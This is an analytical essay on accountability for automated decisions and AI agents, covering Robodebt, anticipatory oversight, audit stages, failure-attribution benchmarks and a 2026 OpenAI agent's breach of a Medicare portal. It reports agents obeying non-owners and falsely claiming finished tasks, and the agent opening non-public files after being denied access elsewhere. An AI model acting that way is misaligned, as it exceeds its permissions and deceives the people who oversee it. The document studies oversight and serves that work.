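In Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, the agency removed most of the human checks, and the rule behind the software was wrong. The scheme's central calculation was simple division, though Constantino calls it an AI system. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, published its findings in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

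Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office mostly held annual figures. The scheme divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200. She earns nothing while claiming, so she is entitled to A$500 a fortnight. Averaging her annual income gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, which would entitle her to only A$100. The department therefore claims that she owes A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

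The department had used averages before, but its officers had also investigated mismatches between its records and the tax data, and could ask employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, the department largely abandoned these enquiries. From 2016, it used an online system to ask people to confirm or correct their income, sometimes from several years earlier. If they did not reply or could not find the evidence, the system used the average and raised a debt.

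This put the burden of proof on the recipient. The law required the department to have grounds for believing that someone owed money, and a missing payslip did not provide any, because it did not show that the person had earned the average.

Constantino suggests that proper human oversight might have prevented the worst consequences, but that depends on what the humans could have done. In an earlier phase, compliance officers handled the cases manually and still used averages. Later versions of the scheme offered people more help from staff but kept the averaging. A caseworker who checked the arithmetic would have found it correct, but she would also have needed the time to obtain payslips and the authority to drop a debt when there was no evidence for it.

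### Who answered for Robodebt

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, took detailed concerns as far as the head of her department, but the scheme continued. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal against these rulings and the tribunal did not publish them, so they helped almost nobody except the people who had appealed. They also did not make anyone accountable for the averaging rule.

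The government conceded in November 2019, when the Federal Court declared one woman's debt invalid with both sides' consent. In a later class action, the court recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government repaid that money and cancelled the remaining debts. The class action led to a further A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

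The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, and that the proposal put to Cabinet left this out. It also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. He rejected that finding. Senior people had the information and the authority to stop the scheme, so there was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described.

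The consequences for individuals came late. In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission reported that 12 current and former public servants, including two former department heads, had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times in total. It could not demote or fine those who had already left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate six people the royal commission had referred, then reversed that decision in February 2025 after an independent review.

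The government accepted all the royal commission's recommendations, at least in principle. They include a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit those decisions. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on the framework in late 2024. From 10 December 2026, a separate change to privacy law will require organisations to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their software makes or substantially helps to make. A recipient would learn from such a policy that software had calculated her debt, but not that the calculation was unlawful.

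A 2024 reform of the tribunal system may do more to prevent a repeat. It restored the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that can look into problems across many government decisions. A tribunal member who sees the same faulty calculation in case after case can now report the pattern to the council, which can only advise the government to change the rule.

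## AI agents that act on someone's behalf

Robodebt applied the same calculation to hundreds of thousands of cases, so anyone who found the fault in one case had found it in all of them. Reviewers can't check an AI agent this way, because it pursues a goal through a series of actions, using tools such as email or a web browser, and chooses most of those actions itself. An agent that has handled a hundred messages well may still mishandle the next one.

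In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) discuss a secretary agent that manages correspondence for the leader of a research group. It sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings, declines unimportant requests and passes on anything that needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour, from students, collaborators, journalists and administrators.

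### Approvals and totals

Suppose the agent handles 40 items an hour for eight hours, and the group leader takes 30 seconds to approve each one. She would spend 2 hours and 40 minutes a day on approvals, and the agent would have to wait whenever she was busy. She could save time by approving items unread, but then she would not be checking the agent's work.

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study was small and did not involve an agent. An agent's requests may well be harder to judge, since each can depend on what the agent has already done.

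As with the caseworker's overrides, a tester can learn little from how many requests a person approves or interrupts without knowing which ones deserved approval. A user may interrupt more often because the agent is getting worse or because the user has learned where it goes wrong.

The group leader could instead let the agent work and review a weekly summary. Suppose the agent declined 18 of 60 meeting requests, made up of 10 of the 12 from students and only 8 of the other 48. Students tend to ask at short notice, when the diary is already full, so each refusal made sense by itself. A summary that gave only the overall refusal rate of 30% would look reasonable and hide the pattern. Even a summary that showed the pattern would arrive after the students had gone a week without supervision.

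Checking each action would not have revealed this problem either. Baum and colleagues argue that some harms exist only across many actions, and that a reviewer can recognise them only by comparing the whole series with a standard set beforehand.

### Setting the terms in advance

Baum and colleagues propose that the principal, the person for whom the agent acts, should do much of her overseeing before the agent starts. They call this anticipatory oversight. The principal writes a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content. For the secretary agent, it might include:

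- **Purposes:** keep the diary workable and protect time for supervising students.
- **Limits on authority:** send published papers to anyone who asks, but never send an unpublished manuscript.
- **Considerations for cases that no rule settles:** students depend on her advice, even if they ask for it late.
- **Conditions for escalation:** stop and ask her before declining the same student twice.

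After the agent has worked for a while, she compares its record with the agenda and revises the agenda. The pattern of declined meetings might show her a commitment to students that she had never thought to write down. The cycle then repeats. She still intervenes while the agent is working, but mainly when an escalation condition is met.

Baum and colleagues do not expect the person an agent acts for to foresee everything. Many of the agenda's terms come from her roles, since her university's confidentiality policy binds her whether or not she mentions it. They also want the agenda to contain reasons that can outweigh one another. For example, she may usually decline unsolicited media requests but want to accept one from an old collaborator, which an agent that had only the rule would decline.

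In terms of meaningful human control, the agenda sets out the principal's distal reasons so that the agent can track them. The emphasis on roles also responds to Veluwenkamp's worry that some reasons belong to nobody in particular. Even if everyone has reason to respect confidentiality, the university's confidentiality policy applies to the principal as a member of that university, so an agent that tracks the policy is tracking her reasons. This response works only if an identifiable person holds such a role.

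### Three requirements and four failures

An agenda is useful only if the software can act on it, so Baum and colleagues set three requirements for the technology. The agenda must be articulable, which means that the principal can express it as reasons with exceptions and the software does not reduce them to a closed list of rules. The agent's conduct must be inspectable, so that she can compare many actions with the agenda at once. A million correct written justifications would fail this requirement if nobody had time to read them. The agenda must also be modifiable, so that her corrections reach the agent quickly and reliably. If she changes the priority of student meetings on Monday and the agent applies the change on Friday, she cannot learn from a review on Wednesday whether it worked.

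The process can fail at four points, and different people have to answer for each:

| Failure | In the secretary example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | She never mentions supervising students | The principal |
| Translation | She mentions it, but the software turns it into "first come, first served" | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent has the right instruction and sends out a manuscript anyway | The provider |
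| Inspection | Nobody compares the agent's record with the agenda | The principal if she was careless, the provider if the record was unreadable |

Specification and translation failures can look the same from outside, since the students lose their meetings either way. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the original agenda and the instructions the agent received.

Baum and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues that found eleven kinds of failure in live agents. Some agents obeyed people who did not own them, and some reported that they had finished tasks when they had not. False reports are especially damaging because they corrupt the record that the principal is supposed to inspect.

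Baum and colleagues suspect that current agents do not meet the three requirements in any demanding sense. They argue that if high-risk agents cannot be overseen effectively without anticipatory oversight, organisations should postpone using them until the technology improves. Their conclusion depends on that condition, which may not hold for every agent. For example, a simpler arrangement might be safe enough for an agent that prepares changes for a person to release in one batch, although somebody would have to show that the person really checks the batch.

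Baum and colleagues also think their proposal fits the way the EU's AI Act divides oversight duties between providers and deployers. It is unclear whether a deployer who writes a detailed agenda modifies the system enough to take on a provider's duties as well.

### Answering without fault

Suppose the group leader writes a sensible agenda, reads the records and makes corrections, but a collaborator's confidential draft still gets out through an exchange unlike any the agent has had before. She was not careless and could not have foreseen the exchange, but Baum and colleagues hold that she must still answer to the collaborator. They call this strict moral answerability, a concept from Kiener's earlier work. Like a strict offence in law, it does not depend on fault.

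Answering, in this sense, means giving reasons. She might justify what happened by showing that nothing was wrong with it, or concede a fault but offer an excuse, such as a gap in the agenda that she could not reasonably have noticed. She could also argue that the agent did not cause the harm, or that her role did not require her to guard against it. If she can do none of these, she can acknowledge the harm and apologise. She becomes open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. Duff's driver, whose steering failed, is in a similar position.

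The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, which nobody has when the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The group leader had no chance to stop this particular leak, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks. Taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against a leak, so the earlier chance is enough to make her answerable.

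Kiener's reply is convincing when a familiar type of harm happens in an unfamiliar way. It is weaker when the type of harm is new, because nobody can take precautions against something they have never imagined. Defenders could describe the harm more broadly, for example as "damage to a colleague", but a broad enough description would make the person in the role answerable for nearly everything. How far strict answerability extends therefore depends on how specifically a role defines the harms its holder must prevent.

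If the software also failed, the provider is answerable too. Baum and colleagues hold that more responsibility for one person does not mean less for the others. The principal and the provider each owe the collaborator a full answer. This closes the responsibility gap in the sense that someone always owes an account, but it does not settle who should pay compensation. The principal and the provider may also each wait for the other to reply to the collaborator.

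Moral luck is another difficulty. Two group leaders could write identical agendas with equal care, and only one might meet a case the agenda doesn't cover. Baum and colleagues concede that their scheme moves this luck without removing it. Both leaders remain answerable for what their agents do, whatever happens, and an innocent gap in the agenda counts as an excuse. But once harm has made the gap look obvious, the unlucky leader still depends on a forum to recognise that it was innocent. Dated drafts of the agenda would help her show what she had considered.

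An organisation could write an agenda, schedule inspections and file reports without changing anything the agent does. Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal could create this illusion of control. They claim only that it makes the illusion easier to spot, because an outsider can tell a set of reasons from a compliance checklist, and a real interpretation of the agent's conduct from a collection of logs, but someone still has to check. A reviewer could change one priority in a test copy of the agenda and see whether the agent's decisions change, or ask what the organisation revised after its last ten inspections. If it revised nothing, either the agent performs unusually well or nobody is really supervising it.

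### From permission to contestation

An agenda covers an agent's overall conduct, but the collaborator whose draft leaked wants to know about one email. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) propose following a single action through seven stages. They also audited 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, to see which safeguards a reader could identify. The last column below shows how many documents had the closest matching feature clearly visible.

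| Stage | Question about the leaked draft | Clearly visible |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who allowed the agent to send this file, and to whom? | 17 |
| Action | Which tool did the agent use to send it? | 40 |
| Trace | What record connects the principal's request to the email? | 37 |
| Checkpoint | Could anyone have stopped the email before it went? | 6 |
| Validation | Did anything independent of the agent check the recipient? | 4 |
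| Recovery | Can anyone withdraw the file or repair the damage? | 2 |
| Contestation | How can the collaborator object, and who must reply? | 1 |

The stages have to work together. A checkpoint for deleting files does not help if the harm comes from sending one, and an appeals office can do little if the collaborator has no way to identify the email. Shi and DiFranzo do not count asking the same model to check its own work as independent validation, or trying a failed task again as recovery. They think the harder an action is to repair, the stronger the checkpoint before it should be. For example, a booking agent should pause before it buys a non-refundable ticket and show the final price, the restrictions and the travellers' names.

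The low numbers reflect what these documents make public, not which safeguards exist. They also leave out partial descriptions. Another 40 documents mentioned checkpoints without making clear when or over what a person would step in, and 38 partly described recovery. People usually write research papers to show what an agent can do, so few would have reason to describe a complaints procedure. The 17 other documents showed much the same pattern, but that is a small group. The researchers chose documents rich in technical detail. One person coded them, and another might have drawn the line between clear and partial descriptions differently.

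The imbalance still gives some indication of who can use the available evidence. Thirty documents clearly noted that agents affect people other than their users, but only a general framework for contestable AI clearly explained how to challenge a decision. Developers can study a detailed trace to fix a fault, while a collaborator who receives an email may not know that an agent sent it.

An agenda can reveal problems that the seven stages would not. Each declined student meeting might have proper permission, a complete trace and a way to appeal, but the pattern of refusals would still be invisible. An organisation that uses agents needs to review individual actions and longer patterns separately.

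### Limited and revocable authority

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in 2026. Shi and DiFranzo place it among frameworks that treat risk as something an organisation manages throughout a system's life. They contrast these institutional commitments with controls on particular actions. Authenticated delegation, which South and colleagues proposed in 2025, is one approach to such controls. It limits the scope of an agent's authority and makes that authority auditable and revocable.

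A governance framework can guide a university that is deciding whether to use secretary agents and who should be in charge of them. Once the agents are in use, a delegation scheme can stop one of them from opening the manuscript folder. Neither replaces the other, because a university with an excellent policy could still give its agents access to everything, and one that restricts each agent's access precisely might not have decided who will answer a complaint.

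An agent's technical access is also broader than the permission a person means to give it. An agent that can edit a shared calendar can cancel a colleague's meeting, even though the group leader never had the authority to allow that. Limits on the agent's access therefore need to reflect other people's rights as well as the leader's wishes. Revoking access stops the agent from sending more emails but does not recall those it has already sent.

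### Finding the step that failed

Baum and colleagues leave out tasks that several agents share, where it can be hard to tell which agent caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether software can identify that agent. It contains records of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, with labels for the agent and the step responsible.

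Suppose three agents prepare a travel quote in 20 steps. At step 4, the first agent copies a fare of £810 as £180. At step 12, the second puts £180 into the quote, and at step 18, the third checks the quote and approves it. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an error is decisive if correcting that step, and letting the rest of the task unfold from there, would turn failure into success. When several steps qualify, the earliest is the target:

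i* = the smallest i for which correcting step i rescues the task.

Correcting any of the three steps would have fixed the quote, so the rule selects step 4 and the first agent. This is useful to a developer who wants to remove the source of the error, but less helpful to a manager who bought the checking agent to catch such mistakes.

Other researchers define responsibility differently. The instructions in *VerifyMAS* (2026) allow several agents to be responsible, but exclude one that followed another's faulty instructions without adding an error of its own. When no single correction would save the task, for instance because two agents made separate mistakes, *DCFA* (2026) selects the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects to having a single right answer, and introduces a benchmark that keeps several annotators'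 judgements and their reasons. An appeals panel would probably find those reasons more useful than one label.

A method's score also depends on what counts as a correct answer. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) measures how often a method names the right agent, the right step, or a step within a fixed distance of the right one. In the travel example, a random guess has a one in three chance of naming the right agent and a one in 20 chance of naming the right step. If an answer within two steps counts as correct, a guess near the middle has a one in four chance, because it covers five of the 20 steps. A high score therefore means little unless the reader knows the number of agents, the length of the task and the permitted distance.

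Even a perfect method would find only a causal contribution. The first agent cannot explain itself to a forum or bear consequences in any useful sense, so an investigator still has to ask who chose it, who tested it and who decided that one check was enough. The investigator may also be unable to get the evidence. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a supervisor may see only the final output, while another company holds the logs of the step that mattered.

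### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened public and non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) follows the case through almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which an Australian minister tabled in parliament that November at a senator's request. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

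| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opened the files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, provides for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff found the email in a daily check |
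| 15 September | They confirmed that the portal had a weakness |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident |
| 24 September | The government announced it |

The Australian government first heard of the breach 83 days after it happened. OpenAI had known for at least 29 of those days. The news then took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office from the agency's inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

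Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* explains that companies could decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, so the first of Bovens's three stages, informing the forum, depended here on OpenAI's goodwill. Parliament, the press and several agencies could have questioned the company, but none of them knew about the incident.

The case also shows that a system can keep a good trace and still lack a checkpoint. OpenAI's records were good enough to find the incident weeks later among what it called billions of runs. But when the portal denied the agent access to some information, nothing made the agent stop and consult a person. It would be sensible to require that step whenever somebody else's system denies access, since OpenAI had no authority over those files and so could not delegate any to the agent.

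When questioned, OpenAI said its models had taken actions the company did not intend, though nobody had seriously suggested the actions were intentional. The statement does not explain what precautions OpenAI had taken, or why it waited about four weeks after recording the incident to send an email. Sam Altman, its chief executive, came closer to an answer when he acknowledged problems with the company's protocols, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

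The government's own account is also open to question. In September, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the breach relatively minor and said the agent's activity on three other public websites appeared entirely normal. One of those websites belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to the Medicare portal. The agent may have obtained only public information from the institute, but it is hard to call the failed attempt normal.

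The consequences have so far been mostly political. The prime minister's department led a taskforce, and officials considered whether to refer the matter to the police, according to Dünya's *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi*. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within set deadlines. It also plans a regulator that can evaluate models independently and impose penalties, and it intends to put these measures into law in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome compulsory reporting of breaches by their agents.

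The review also proposed a new offence for companies that develop a harmful model and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This would punish fault, so a company that had taken reasonable steps could defend itself. Compulsory reporting is closer to strict answerability, because a company would have to account for an incident whether or not it had been careless. Deadlines for companies will achieve less if nobody reads the reports promptly, as when OpenAI's email went unread in the agency's inbox for almost 36 hours.
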